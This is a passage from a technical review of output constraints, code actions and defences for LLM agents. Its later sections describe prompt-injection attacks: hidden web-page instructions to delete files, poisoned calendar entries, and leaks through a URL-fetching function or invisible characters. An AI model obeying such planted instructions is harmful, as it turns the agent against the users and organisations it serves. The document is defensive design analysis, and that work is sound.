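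Validity constraints gave the more consistent gains. Llama3-8B answered 53.6% of the four-name problems correctly when it reasoned freely before giving its answer in JSON. Enforcing the format made no difference, but requiring exactly four letters raised the score to 71.0%. In one problem, a model's reasoning listed the letters o, y, a and a, but its answer was "oya". The four-letter rule restored the missing "a". Such a rule helps when the model reasons correctly but miscopies the answer. It can't correct reasoning that lists the wrong letters, because it accepts any four.

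Format constraints helped most when a model ignored the requested format. With its reasoning inside the JSON, Qwen3.5-9B scored 23.1% on the same problems without enforcement and 86.7% when the software enforced the format. Strict marking can inflate such gains, because the test failed correct JSON if the model wrapped it in code-block markers. An application that accepts these markers would gain less from enforcing the format.

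Two other results show that constraints can harm performance. In a small experiment with film reviews, the prompt asked for "Positive" or "Negative", but the mask allowed only substitutes such as "Enjoyable" and "Disappointing". Accuracy fell by between 5.6 and 9.2 percentage points across four models, even though a suitable word was still available for every review. Nguyen and colleagues consider this promising for filtering prohibited words. For agents, it is also a reason to be careful about blocking a model's most likely output, because the replacement may mean something else. Making models start with "Let's think step by step" generally helped in mathematics, but it lowered Qwen3.5-4B's performance on the competition problems by 6.6%.

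### Answering without room to reason

The proof compares answers that follow the same reasoning, so it doesn't apply when a constraint prevents the model from reasoning at all. A fixed menu can do this if the model has to write its choice first. *CRANE* (Banerjee, Suresh et al., 2025) proves that a model in this position can solve only a limited class of problems, however well it is trained.

The limit arises because a language model passes its input through a fixed number of layers to produce each token. A longer input gives each layer more to do in parallel but doesn't add layers. Some problems appear to need a series of steps that grows with the size of the input, such as deciding whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way links. A bank faces this problem when it asks whether stolen money could have reached an account through a chain of transfers. The answer is only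 yes or no, but finding it may require following many transfers.

A model that must answer at once from a finite set can solve only problems in the complexity class TC⁰, meaning those that circuits of fixed depth and reasonable size can solve. The route problem is outside TC⁰ unless TC⁰ equals NL, a class that contains it, and most theorists believe the two are different.

Letting the model write before it answers removes this limit. Each token becomes part of the input for the next, so every token adds another pass through the layers. Banerjee and colleagues show that a grammar of the form "reasoning, then answer" is enough, even if the answer must still come from the finite set. For any procedure that finishes in a reasonable number of steps, some model of fixed depth can write out the steps and then give the permitted answer.

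This result shows what is possible, not that any particular trained model will carry out the right steps. The limit also concerns problems that can grow without bound, so it doesn't imply that a three-entry menu makes a model worse at deciding about one broken jug. The theorem covers only finite sets of outputs, so it doesn't address schemas with a free-text field.

The paper's decoding method, also called CRANE, lets the model write freely until it produces an opening marker, two left-pointing angle brackets. The mask then applies until the closing marker. Banerjee and colleagues tested nine open models on word problems in which letters replace the numbers and the answer is a formula. The largest gain was 10 points, for DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. It solved 13% of the problems when it had to write the formula immediately under a mask, 21% when it reasoned freely without a mask, and 31%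 with CRANE.

The same tests suggest that the damage came from the lack of reasoning, not from the mask. When the models had to answer without step-by-step reasoning, adding the mask changed their scores by between −1 and +5 points. A second test had models translate sentences into formal logic, using a grammar that allowed reasoning in comments. Llama-3.1-8B scored 32.0% with no mask, 39.4% with the mask on throughout, and 46.3% with CRANE.

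### How the evidence changed

The worry about reasoning goes back to *Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024), which reported that models reasoned worse when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. GPT-3.5 Turbo did much worse in JSON mode on a task that involved joining the last letters of words, because it put the answer field before the reason field in every response and so answered before reasoning. In classification tasks, format restrictions often did no harm and sometimes helped, probably because they ruled out answers that weren't on the list of options.

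Later work weakened this evidence. *Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) found mistakes in the 2024 study's prompts. Some prompts listed seven options but described them as "four", and some of the worked examples belonged to a different task. The format instructions also varied between tasks. All the models from the 2024 study are now old, so its figures are mainly of historical interest.

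*The Format Tax*, from April 2026, is a more careful test. Lee and colleagues gave ten models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON, XML or two document formats, Markdown and LaTeX. For the six open-weight models, they compared formatted answers with free-form ones for every combination of model, subject and format, with and without a mask. Formatted answers were significantly less accurate in 72 of the 144 comparisons and significantly more accurate in four. Chance alone would produce about seven significant differences.

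The study measures the effect of asking for a format separately from the effect of enforcing it. The averages for the open-weight models were as follows.

| Condition | Outputs in valid format | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| No format requested | Not applicable | 61.5% |
| Format requested in the prompt | 55.7% | 57.3% |
| Format requested and enforced by a mask | 92.2% | 55.7% |

Asking for a format lowered scores by 4.2 points, and enforcing it with a mask lowered them by another 1.6, so a developer who removes the mask but still asks for JSON avoids only the smaller part of the loss. One likely cause is that models write less when they have to follow a format. The formatted answer was shorter than the free-form one in 71% of cases, and correct answers became wrong most often where the length changed most.

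Two differences between the studies explain much of the apparent conflict between the extra 1.6 points and the finding in *Constrained Decoding* that masking helps. First, Lee and colleagues looked for the answer even in malformed outputs, whereas Nguyen and colleagues counted those outputs as wrong. Looking for the answer better measures how well the model reasoned, but counting malformed outputs as wrong is closer to what an agent achieves, because software can't carry out a request it can't parse. Second, *The Format Tax* applied the mask to reasoning written inside the format, so the mask could change the reasoning, which the proof holds fixed.

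Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, did about as well or slightly better when the prompt asked for a format. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points on average. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models did better because of special training on formats or general improvement, because the models' developers haven't published the details. The three newer models are also among their developers' smaller, cheaper ones, and three are too few to establish how frontier models behave.

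GPT-5.4 nano was an exception once the service enforced a grammar. Enforced JSON caused little trouble, but enforced XML lowered its mathematics score by 59.4 points. The model filled the answer field with remarks about how it was going to solve the problem and never solved it, yet every such output satisfied the grammar. The older GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% on an XML prompt where the newer model scored 29.5%, probably because the newer model's training on structured output concentrated on JSON, according to Lee and colleagues. Developers can't assume that a model that handles one enforced format well will handle another, or that a newer model will handle a format as well as the one it replaces.

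### Tool calls from small models

Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling. Their formats only changed how an answer looked, whereas the schema for a tool call can also rule out wrong calls. *The Constraint Tax* (Ray, 2026) tested something closer to a tool call, but with models small enough to run on a phone or an ordinary computer.

In Ray's main test, three models with at most 1.7 billion parameters answered the same 1,000 simple problems in several output modes. In one mode the prompt asked for JSON, and in another a mask enforced a schema with room only for the answer. The mask raised the share of valid outputs from 61.5% to 100%, but correct answers fell from 19.7% to 11.0%, and outputs that were valid but wrong rose from 49.5% to 88.9%. The share that were both valid and correct, and so usable by software, hardly changed, from 12.0% to 11.0%. The mask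 mostly turned errors that software would reject into errors it would accept. One of the three models improved with the mask, because it had been poor at producing JSON without it.

In the second test, a model with 1.5 billion parameters received 200 requests to schedule a meeting and had to produce a tool call with the date, time, duration, attendee and topic. When the prompt only asked for JSON, every call was valid and 91.5% were correct. When a mask enforced the schema, every call was still valid but only 48.0% were correct. In 102 of the 104 failures, only the duration was wrong. For example, the model booked 180 minutes when asked for a 30-minute meeting. The schema allowed this because it accepted any whole number of at least 1.

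This drop is hard to reconcile with the proof in *Constrained Decoding* unless something else differed between the runs or the mask blocked some correct calls. Without the mask, the model already wrote valid calls that were nearly always right, and a mask that permitted those exact calls would have left them unchanged. Grammar software can require one order of fields or one style of spacing, which blocks a call with the right contents if the model would have formatted it differently. The proof applies to an exact sequence of tokens, so it does not cover other sequences with the same meaning.

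Ray treats the loss as a property of the whole serving system, including the tokeniser and the grammar software. One model's score changed when Ray moved it from one serving program to another. The study has a single author and used synthetic tasks and no model above 3 billion parameters, so the 43.5-point drop is not an estimate of what a large commercial model would lose. The study does show that a developer should run the same requests with and without the mask before relying on it, and compare the actions as well as the formats.

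### Reasoning first and constraining afterwards

All these studies suggest the same remedy: let the model reason in free text and constrain only the final output. *The Format Tax* tested two ways of doing this. In the two-step method, the model answers freely and a second request converts the answer into the required format. In the scratchpad method, the model reasons in a hidden scratchpad before writing its formatted answer. Compared with asking for the format straight away, the two-step method significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened it in two. The scratchpad improved accuracy in 43 and worsened it in 11, but its average gain was larger, at 9.2 points against 6.8. The two-step method also takes longer and roughly doubles the number of tokens.

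*Thinking Before Constraining* (Nguyen et al., January 2026) does the same job in a single request. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token. The software then turns on the mask, and the model writes its final answer in the required format.

If an opening curly bracket triggers the mask, the mask can cut the model's reasoning short and force an answer, because a model may use that bracket while reasoning as well as to begin a JSON object. On school mathematics, this lowered performance by more than 30%. The problem almost disappeared when the only trigger was the token that marks the end of the model's output. Formatting the answer then added only 5 to 20 tokens.

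With this method, Llama3-8B solved 77.9% of the school mathematics problems, compared with 48.9% when it had to reason inside the JSON format and 74.7% when a larger model extracted the answer from its free text in a second step. Nguyen and colleagues also claim gains of up to 27%, but they use different baselines in the abstract and the results section, so the individual scores are more informative. Their comparison with CRANE is weaker evidence, because they marked their own outputs by hand and took CRANE's scores from the earlier paper. They do identify a plausible weakness in CRANE. Its mask also applies to formulas in the middle of the reasoning, so a model can't use a rounding function there if the grammar leaves it out.

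Ray's small models benefited too. In a smaller study of four models, 26.8% of answers were correct when the schema had room only for the answer. Adding a field for a short rationale raised this to 36.5%, and reasoning first and formatting afterwards raised it to 40.7%. In the calendar test, ordinary code could repackage the calls that the model had written without a mask, which kept the accuracy at 91.5%.

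For the furniture shop, this means letting the assistant work out the refund in text that no software acts on, then making it fill in the restricted form. If the shop wants everything in one JSON object, the field for reasons should come before the field for the amount. The separate text also restores some of the warning that the mask removed, because a person or a program can notice the mismatch if the assistant calculates £800 in the text and the form then contains £80.

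Developers can therefore avoid most of the measured harm to reasoning, unless the schema leaves out the right answer. A model can't output what the grammar forbids, however well it reasons. There is also less evidence for agents than for exam questions. Apart from Ray's calendar, these experiments tested single answers to single problems, with simple formats and no tools. An agent that makes dozens of tool calls in a row has many more chances to carry a small error forward, which none of the experiments measured.

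### Valid but wrong

Passing a format check is evidence that an action is correct only if correct outputs pass more often than wrong ones. When a mask makes every output valid, they all pass, so the check can't help separate correct outputs from wrong ones. If 10% of the shop's refunds are wrong, 10% of the refunds that pass the check are wrong too.

Even without a mask, validity can be a poor guide to correctness. Ray's figures imply that in the main test, when the prompt only asked for JSON, about 20% of both valid and invalid outputs had the right answer. The rates differed within particular tasks. In arithmetic, about 10% of the valid outputs were right, compared with 43% of the invalid ones, but in simple true-or-false logic, valid outputs were right far more often than invalid ones.

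A correct final answer can also hide faulty reasoning. *Thinking Before Constraining* illustrates its method with a puzzle about dancers who keep swapping partners. The model gets several of the swaps wrong but still names the right partner at the end, then produces a well-formed object containing the right letter. Software that receives only the object can't detect the mistakes, which could have led to the wrong partner if the swaps had been slightly different.

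Ray recommends that developers track the rate of valid but wrong outputs separately, because parser error reports will never include them. Measuring that rate requires checking outputs against information outside the schema. For the calendar, that information is the duration in the user's request. The furniture shop can compare the refund with the price of the broken item, which would catch a £50 refund for an £80 lamp. This comparison would not catch a refund for the wrong item at that item's correct price, so the shop also has to check which item the customer reported as broken.

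## Tool calls or code, and the cost to what an agent can do

Letting a model reason before it fills in a form improves its answers but doesn't add to the actions the form allows. Some missing actions are single steps, such as the half refund that the jug seller's menu left out, and others are combinations of steps. For example, an agent that can look up one order and refund one order may still be unable to do both for every order in a week.

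### One task in two forms

Suppose a shop promises free shipping on orders over £100, but a fault charged every customer for shipping last week. An employee asks the assistant to refund the customers who should not have paid. The shop took 40 orders that week, and 12 of them were over £100.

With typed tool calls, the assistant first calls a function that lists the week's order numbers. It then looks up each of the 40 orders, works out which totals exceed £100 and makes 12 refund calls, bringing the total to 53. Many services let a model request several calls at once, so the job might take only three rounds. Even then, the details of every order pass through the model, which has to copy 12 order numbers correctly into the last round.

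A *code action* is an output that is a program. For this task, four lines are enough:

```
for number in list_orders("last week"):
    order = look_up(number)
    if order.total > 100:
        refund_shipping(number)
```

The first line fetches the list and repeats the indented lines for each order. The program still makes 53 function calls, but the model produces only one output, and ordinary software does the comparing and copying. The program would be the same length for 4,000 orders.

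The chain of tool calls can in principle do the whole job too, but developers limit how many steps an agent may take, a model can hold only a limited amount of text at once, and errors accumulate. If each call is right 99.5% of the time, independently of the others, all 53 calls are right in only about 77% of attempts. Code can also do calculations that no function on the list provides, such as averaging the delivery times of all orders sent to Scotland.

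A loop only helps if software can test its condition. A program can compare a total with £100, but to refund every customer with a reasonable complaint, the model would have to read each complaint. Anthropic considers code a natural fit for loops, conditions and data handling, and adds that agents need to be able to choose between code and model inference.

### The origin of the claim for code

Researchers had already used model-written code to control robots and game characters. In *Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) proposed Python as a single format for all of an agent's actions. In their method, CodeAct, software runs each program the model writes and returns the result or error message, so the model can correct itself on the next turn. They argued that models should be good at this because their training data contains a lot of code and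 few examples of tool calls.

"Executable Code Actions Elicit Better LLM Agents" tested 17 models. On tasks that needed only one call, code did about as well as or better than JSON and plain text for most of the models. On 82 harder tasks, which typically needed several calls to several tools, code had the highest success rate for 12 of the 17. The best model, a version of GPT-4, solved 74.4% of these harder tasks with code, 53.7% with text and 52.4% with JSON, and it needed about two fewer turns with code. All of these models are now obsolete, so the scores are weak evidence about current agents, but the argument that code helps because it can loop and reuse intermediate results still applies.

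### Running out of steps

*Simulate to Generalize* (Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) describes SIMSAT, a system built at Apple to produce training examples for agents. One model attempts invented tasks and also simulates the apps they involve, and a second model judges the finished attempts. The researchers ran the system once with Python programs and once with JSON tool calls, limited to one call per step. They stopped any attempt that went beyond 50 steps, so an agent that needed 53 JSON calls to refund the shipping would have failed.

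The step limit stopped about 13.5% of all attempts in the JSON run and 0.01% in the Python run. Of the 7,979 JSON attempts that Lee, Chowdhury and colleagues discarded, 25.76% had hit the limit, compared with only one of the 4,244 discarded Python attempts. They attribute the difference to Python's greater expressiveness, since one Python step can carry out a whole procedure. Among attempts that finished, the judge rejected 32.1% with JSON and 21.9% with Python. The researchers blame JSON's higher rejection rate on dropped conditions, out-of-date values and shortcuts taken during long repetitions.

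The simulator also broke down more often with Python, in about 11% of attempts compared with 5% for JSON. One cause was programs that made too many calls in a single step. A real payment service might have carried out those calls.

The two runs used different sets of tasks, and many were designed to require repetition. A service that accepts several calls per step would also narrow the gap. The figures are therefore good evidence that allowing only one call per step can make long procedures impractical, but weaker evidence of how often this happens in ordinary work.

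### Fourteen models on the same questions

In *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (August 2026), Patel, Sen and colleagues compared tool calls and code more closely. They gave 14 models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same 309 items from BFCL v4, a standard test of function calling. Each model answered each item once with JSON calls and once with a Python script that called the same functions. An answer counted as correct only if it contained every required call with the right arguments.

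Code matched or beat JSON for 11 of the 14 models. GPT-5.6 Sol rose from 72.2% with JSON to 82.8% with code. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini fell by 20 to 27 points. They wrote the two characters "\n" where the script needed a real line break, so any script longer than one line failed to run. Patel and colleagues conclude that success with code depends on a model's generation. That fits most of the results, but GPT-5.4-mini came out in March 2026, months after the GPT-5 models that did better with code.

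These three failures put JSON ahead of code on average. Across all 14 models, JSON averaged 78.6% and code 77.0%, but without the three, JSON averaged 78.0% and code 82.3%. Some of the newest models' gain also comes from their low JSON scores. GPT-5.6 Sol did worse at JSON calls than the much older GPT-4o, which scored 81.9%.

Code's advantage also depended on the number of calls. In a separate test of 52 chains, where each call depends on the one before, code was 18.8 percentage points more accurate than tool calls on chains of 12 or more calls, but no more accurate on short ones. Only ten of the chains had 13 or more calls. Over all lengths, code did better for six models, worse for seven and the same for one. Claude Haiku 4.5's accuracy, for example, fell from 88.5% with tool calls to 73.1% with code.

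Results were also mixed for independent calls. On the main test's items that needed several such calls, code was 14.1 points less accurate than JSON on average, partly because of the line-break failures. With 7 to 48 calls at once, code matched or beat JSON for 13 models. Claude Sonnet 5 listed up to 70 JSON calls without leaving any out but failed every time with 100, while its scripts made all 100. GPT-5.6 Sol managed 100 either way, so JSON itself doesn't impose this limit.

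Most differences for individual models are small compared with their uncertainty. Each main score has a margin of roughly four or five points either way. Among the 11 models that held level or improved, only GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Terra have ranges that don't overlap. The researchers do not claim that any single model's result is significant.

The functions in the test were stubs that returned their own arguments and contacted no real service. In one chain, the model had to find the circumference of a circle and use it as the side of a square. Its script called the circumference function, ignored the result and calculated the number itself. A refund program can't calculate an order's total this way, because it needs the figure from the shop's database. With stubs, a wrong call only lowered the model's score, so the study doesn't measure harm.

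### Coding agents with only one tool

Coding agents usually have separate tools for reading, searching and editing files, as well as a shell. *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (Yang, Yu and Desell, 2026) tests whether agents need those separate tools. The study ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, and OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, under three conditions: the agent's normal tools, a shell with tools for reading and searching, or a single tool that ran Python and shell commands. Each agent attempted 93 computing problems and 100 repairs to existing software, three times each under every condition.

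The table compares the single code tool with the cheaper of the other two conditions.

| Agent and task | Change in success rate (points) | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, computing | 0.0 | −24.6% |
| Codex, computing | +2.5 | −6.7% (not significant) |
| Claude Code, repairs | −1.7 | +14.4% (not significant) |
| Codex, repairs | +0.3 | −19.9% |

No change in success rate was significant. Costs varied because of how the agents worked. Claude Code had to write a script for every file edit, which raised its output on repairs by 40%. Codex combined several look-ups in one script and printed less of what it found.

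This restriction removed tools but little expressiveness, since the remaining tool could still read, change or delete any file the agent could reach. The equal success rates suggest that agents lose little when developers remove tools whose work a shell can do. They don't show that typed calls are as capable as code, because all three conditions let the agents run code. Yang and colleagues also switched off the agents' sandboxes and approval gates, so the results are not evidence about safety. For Codex, only a prompt instruction enforced the restriction, although the agent very rarely used the forbidden editing tool.

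### What code adds in risk

Developers can review functions one at a time, but a program can combine them in ways that nobody reviewed. Ten functions allow 100,000 sequences of five calls, even ignoring their arguments. One function might export the customer list for the shop's accountant, and another might email a file to any address. Each is reasonable alone, but together they can send every customer's details to a stranger. An agent with typed calls can make the same two calls, but the model has to produce a new output between them, which gives a person or a monitoring program a chance to step in.

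A loop also repeats any mistake inside it. If the shop's database stores totals in pence, a check for totals above 100 accepts every order over £1, and the program refunds shipping on all 40 orders instead of 12. A model that reads the totals one by one could make the same mistake, but it would have more chances to notice.

Code can do more damage at once than separate tool calls, even if it makes no more errors on average. Suppose an agent handles 40 orders with separate tool calls and gets each one wrong 1% of the time. It averages 0.4 errors per job. A program with a 1% chance of containing a mistake that affects all 40 orders has the same average. If the separate errors are independent, the first agent makes more than three in fewer than one job in a thousand, while the program makes 40 errors in one job in a hundred. This difference hardly matters when issuing £5 shipping refunds, but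 it matters a great deal when sending confidential letters.

Employees also know less about what they are approving. An employee who approves the four-line program hasn't seen which orders it will refund, because the program selects them as it runs, so one approval may cover 12 refunds or 40. The shop can reduce this problem by having one program list the orders and amounts for the employee to approve before a second program pays exactly those refunds.

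mbgsec's *Code execution with MCP* (2025), a short commentary, asks why agents should run the tools they write straight away. It suggests sending new tools for review and then letting agents use the approved ones freely within set boundaries. Review makes little sense for a program the shop will use once, since an employee could take longer to check it than to issue the refunds. It makes more sense for a weekly job. The shop could turn the reviewed program into a template with blanks for the dates and the spending limit, which would keep the loop and remove the freedom to rewrite it.

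### Programs that can call only approved functions

A model can still use loops and conditions, without being given a shell, if it writes programs that can call only approved functions, as in the earlier refund example. Anthropic and Cloudflare, a company that hosts and protects websites, have both described this arrangement for tools that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting agents to other systems.

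In *Code Mode*, Varda and Pai describe Cloudflare's September 2025 version. Software turns the description of each connected tool into a function in TypeScript, a programming language. The model sees these functions and a single tool that runs code. When the model writes a program, Cloudflare starts a fresh sandbox with no direct access to the internet. Software outside the sandbox receives each function call, adds the necessary password or key, and passes the request to the right service. Because the passwords and keys stay outside the sandbox, the program can't leak them. The program then prints whatever the model needs to see, and Cloudflare deletes the sandbox.

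For the shipping refunds, the sandbox would offer only the three functions in the program. By March 2026, Cloudflare (2026) had turned code mode on by default in its MCP portals, which connect agents to several sets of tools through one address.

Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, from November 2025, puts more emphasis on token use. An agent with thousands of tools might have to read hundreds of thousands of tokens of tool descriptions before it reads the user's request. If the tools are code files, the agent can open just the ones it needs, which reduces token use from 150,000 to 2,000 in Anthropic's example. A program can also filter a 10,000-row spreadsheet and show the model only five rows, or copy customers' email addresses from one system to another without showing them to the model.

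This protects privacy, and it can also keep hostile instructions from reaching the model if the program is written before the model reads any untrusted material. But a model can't notice a problem in data it never sees. If one of the 12 orders includes a note that the shop has already refunded the shipping, the four-line program will refund it again.

Both companies have a commercial interest in the method, since Cloudflare sells the sandboxes and Anthropic sells models that write code. Their accounts describe designs and examples but don't measure how often the programs do harm. Anthropic acknowledges that running model-written code requires sandboxing, resource limits and monitoring, which direct tool calls avoid.

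### What a sandbox leaves open

A sandbox stops a program from bypassing the approved functions, but not from misusing them. Cloudflare's *Code Mode MCP server patterns* warns that "Code execution does not replace authorization" and tells developers to enforce permissions and any required approval in the software that carries out each call. The shop's refund function should therefore check that the order is over £100 and that nobody has already refunded its shipping. The second check also helps prevent duplicates when a program crashes after six refunds and the agent restarts it from the beginning.

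A function that permits too much can undo much of the sandbox's isolation. The example tools in Varda and Pai's post include a function that fetches any web address. A program can't contact the internet directly, but it could put a customer's details into a web address and use this function to fetch it, which would send the details to whoever runs that site. The developer has to check for such leaks when choosing the functions, because the sandbox allows the call.

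The list of functions can also be so general that it hardly restricts anything. Carey's *Code Mode*, a 2026 post with the same main title as Varda and Pai's, describes giving an agent a whole API, the full set of operations that a service offers to other software. In Cloudflare's design, one function searches the list of operations and another sends a request to any of them. This gives the agent very high coverage, but approving the request function amounts to approving thousands of operations, so the safeguards have to come from the permissions behind it.

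Developers can still inspect a program's effects one at a time. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the software intercepts every call before it takes effect and can request approval, record the call or apply rules for undoing it. OpenAI similarly lets an approval rule pause a program at a call to an MCP tool. The shop could therefore let the loop run and have an employee approve each refund, although 12 approvals would take up some of the time the program saved. If the shop knows roughly how many refunds to expect, software can also count them and stop the program at the thirteenth.

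Another option is to keep consequential actions out of programs. OpenAI lets developers choose whether the model can call each tool directly, only from code, or both ways, and Anthropic also requires developers to mark the tools that code may call. The shop could allow programs to look up orders but accept refunds only as direct tool calls. One program would search the 40 orders and return the 12 that qualify, and the model would then request 12 refunds, each with its own order number. A bug in the loop could still put the wrong orders on the list, but it couldn't issue refunds itself. This works well for a dozen refunds, but with 1,200 the agent would run into the same limits on steps and accuracy that made code attractive.

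## Narrowing an agent that reads untrusted text

If an agent reads customers' emails before it writes a program, a sentence in one of them may affect what the program does. Writing the program before opening any of the emails prevents this. A developer can therefore give an agent wide freedom while it has seen only its user's request, and restrict it once it has read something a stranger could have written.

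### How prompt injection works

A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and the results of its tool calls as one sequence of tokens, and chooses its next action based on all of it. *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents* (2025) identifies this as the root cause of prompt injection. An ordinary computer can mark part of its memory as data, which stops the processor from running anything stored there, but a language model has no equivalent way to mark part of its input. In the paper's example, a user asks for a summary of recent news, and a web page contains a hidden instruction to delete all the user's files. The agent treats the instruction as part of its task and runs the command in its shell.

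Developers can train a model to ignore instructions planted in untrusted text, or use a filter to detect them. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue that these defences make attacks harder but can't rule them out. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current kinds of language model can offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose limiting what agents can do, so that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input can't trigger a consequential action. This rule covers replies as well as tool calls, because a reply can leak data through a link.

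Whether input is untrusted depends on who can write it and what they would gain. When an assistant works with a user's own access, the user's messages pose little risk because the user could do the same things directly. The emails it receives are untrusted because anyone can send them. A shop's public chatbot also has to treat its customers' messages as untrusted.

### Six patterns

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe six ways to build such agents. In the *action-selector* pattern, the model uses a fixed menu or template, as the refund assistant does, but never receives the results of its actions. A customer who asks about her parcel gets a link to her latest order, and hostile text in the order record has no effect because the model doesn't read it. Whoever writes the request can still steer the model to any action on the list. The agent also can't do any task that requires it to look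 something up before deciding what to do.

A *plan-then-execute* agent commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any results. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to her boss, it plans to read the calendar and then send one email to the boss's address. A malicious calendar entry can't add another email or change the address, but it can rewrite the message. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes an agent that finds a company report on the web and emails a summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website could use that email to phish the executive. The pattern can't handle tasks in which the next step depends on the last result. The agent follows even a wrong plan unless the developer lets it make a new one, and if it does so after reading untrusted results, an attacker could influence the new plan.

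For jobs with many documents, the *map-reduce* pattern sends each document to a separate model that has no dangerous tools. Each model returns a narrow answer, such as whether the file is an invoice from this month, and code or another model combines the answers. Instructions in a malicious file can get that file classified as an invoice, but the attacker could have done the same with a fake invoice, and the other files aren't affected. Similarly, hidden text in a résumé can raise that résumé's score in a hiring tool but can't lower anyone else's. The pattern doesn't work for tasks that require reading documents side by side, such as noticing that two suppliers have billed for the same delivery.

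The *dual-model* pattern, which the software developer Simon Willison proposed in 2023, splits the agent in two. A privileged model plans and calls tools but never sees untrusted text, while a quarantined model reads the text but has no tools. The software stores the quarantined model's answer in a variable, which the privileged model can refer to by name without seeing its contents. For example, the privileged model can have the quarantined model extract an address from a message, then tell the software to send a file to the address in the variable. Whoever wrote the message can therefore still choose where the file goes. The agent also can't handle a request such as "do what this email asks", because the privileged model would have to read the email.

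*Code-then-execute* goes further by having the privileged model write a whole program, including the calls to tools and quarantined models, before any untrusted data arrives. The data can determine which branch runs and what the variables contain, but it can't add a branch. This rules out tasks where the model can't work out the necessary branches in advance.

Finally, *context minimisation* protects against instructions in the user's own message. A customer might ask a car dealer's chatbot for a quote and add an instruction to offer a huge discount. The model turns the message into a database query, the software deletes the message, and the model writes its reply from the query results alone. The customer can still influence the query, and the reply can't address anything the query left out, such as a question about delivery dates.

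Most of these patterns don't fully meet the rule if it is taken literally. Sending the user's boss a forged schedule is a harmful action shaped by untrusted input, even though the user asked for the email. Most of the patterns protect the choice and order of actions (*control-flow integrity*) but leave some of the contents open to attack. For instance, a hidden instruction could make an email assistant's quarantined model encode private information in a reply using invisible characters. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge these gaps and recommend combining patterns.

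### A file assistant in five designs

Their example of an assistant that organises files shows the trade-off most clearly. A user might ask it to move all tax-related PDFs into one folder, or to identify songs through an online service and rename the files by artist and title. The attacker controls the name or contents of at least one file.

With an open shell, the assistant can in principle do both jobs. But any file it reads can make it run arbitrary commands, and it might also delete many files by mistake. Allowing only a few commands, such as "find", may not prevent attacks, because badly checked arguments can still let an attacker run other code. The second design keeps the shell and asks the user to confirm each command, a safeguard that depends on the user understanding the command.

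In the third design, an action selector, the developer writes the commands and the model only picks among them. The model never reads the files, so text in them can't hijack it. But it also can't judge which PDFs concern tax, which removes most of the reason for using a language model.

The fourth design lets the assistant commit to the commands it will need. For the tax request, these are "find" and "mv", which moves files. A hijacked assistant could still use them to search for confidential files and move them to a public network drive, because it commits only to the names of the commands and remains free to choose their arguments.

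The fifth design gives each file to an isolated model that returns a single Boolean (true or false) indicating whether the file concerns tax. A controller then moves the files marked true into the tax folder without seeing their contents. A malicious file can influence whether it is moved, but it cannot affect the other files.

This works less well for the songs. A Boolean can't hold an artist's name, so some component has to return text, and an attacker may be able to choose that text. The controller could put the text into the file name without reading it, but the next agent that lists the folder would read it.

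### Judging whether the results are good enough

The database agent in the same paper loses more from being narrowed. It answers questions such as which of two products has the better sales outlook. Without restrictions, it writes a query, looks at the results, and revises the query or the analysis until it decides it has enough to answer. Anyone who can write to the database may be able to plant instructions there.

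In the restricted design, the model writes the query and the code that analyses the results, and only the code handles the data. Instructions planted in the data therefore never reach a model, although a hostile user can still attack through the question. The agent can still run a query and draw a chart, but it can no longer judge whether the results answer the question. If the table held only two months of sales for one product, an agent that read the results might notice and look for another table, while the restricted agent would chart those two months without looking further.

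The file assistant can divide its work into separate questions about each file. Judging whether a set of results is good enough doesn't divide the same way, because it depends on the whole set and on what the user wanted. The model could add checks to its code, such as a count of the months with data, and read that number at little risk. But it would have to choose each check before seeing the data.

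### How much an attacker can send through a channel

A count of months is safer than a paragraph because it can tell the model much less. A channel that accepts N different values carries at most log₂ N bits of information. A Boolean therefore carries 1 bit, and a choice among eight categories carries 3. A summary of 500 free tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 carries up to

500 × log₂ 50,000 ≈ 500 × 15.6 ≈ 7,800 bits.

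Ordinary prose would use far less of the summary's 7,800-bit capacity, but an attacker doesn't have to write ordinary prose. A developer can review every outcome of a 3-bit choice, such as the refund menu, but the summary has too many possible outcomes to review.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues at Microsoft, 2025) describes FIDES, a system whose security rules rank types of output by capacity, with Booleans lowest, then choices from a list, then free text. A policy can let a Boolean from an untrusted email influence a consequential action while blocking free text from the same email. Constrained decoding ensures that the quarantined model's answer has the required type.

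In one example, a user asks the agent to check three emails for a meeting request and create the event if it finds one. The quarantined model reads the emails and returns a Boolean to the planner, the model that chooses the actions. If the Boolean is true, the quarantined model extracts the meeting details into a variable, which goes straight to the calendar tool. The planner receives only 1 bit from the emails, but the emails still determine the time and the guests, so a false request can put a false meeting in the calendar.

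A one-bit output can still cause serious harm. Suppose a shop's agent asks a quarantined model whether a supplier's email confirms delivery, and pays a £20,000 invoice if the answer is yes. An attacker who can change the answer from no to yes gets the invoice paid. A much longer output, such as a 500-token summary in a folder that only staff read, might do very little damage. Limiting an output's capacity reduces the number of outcomes an attacker can choose from, but not the harm each one can do, so the developer still has to check the worst outcome. Before paying the invoice, the shop could require a matching entry in its warehouse records, which the supplier can't edit.

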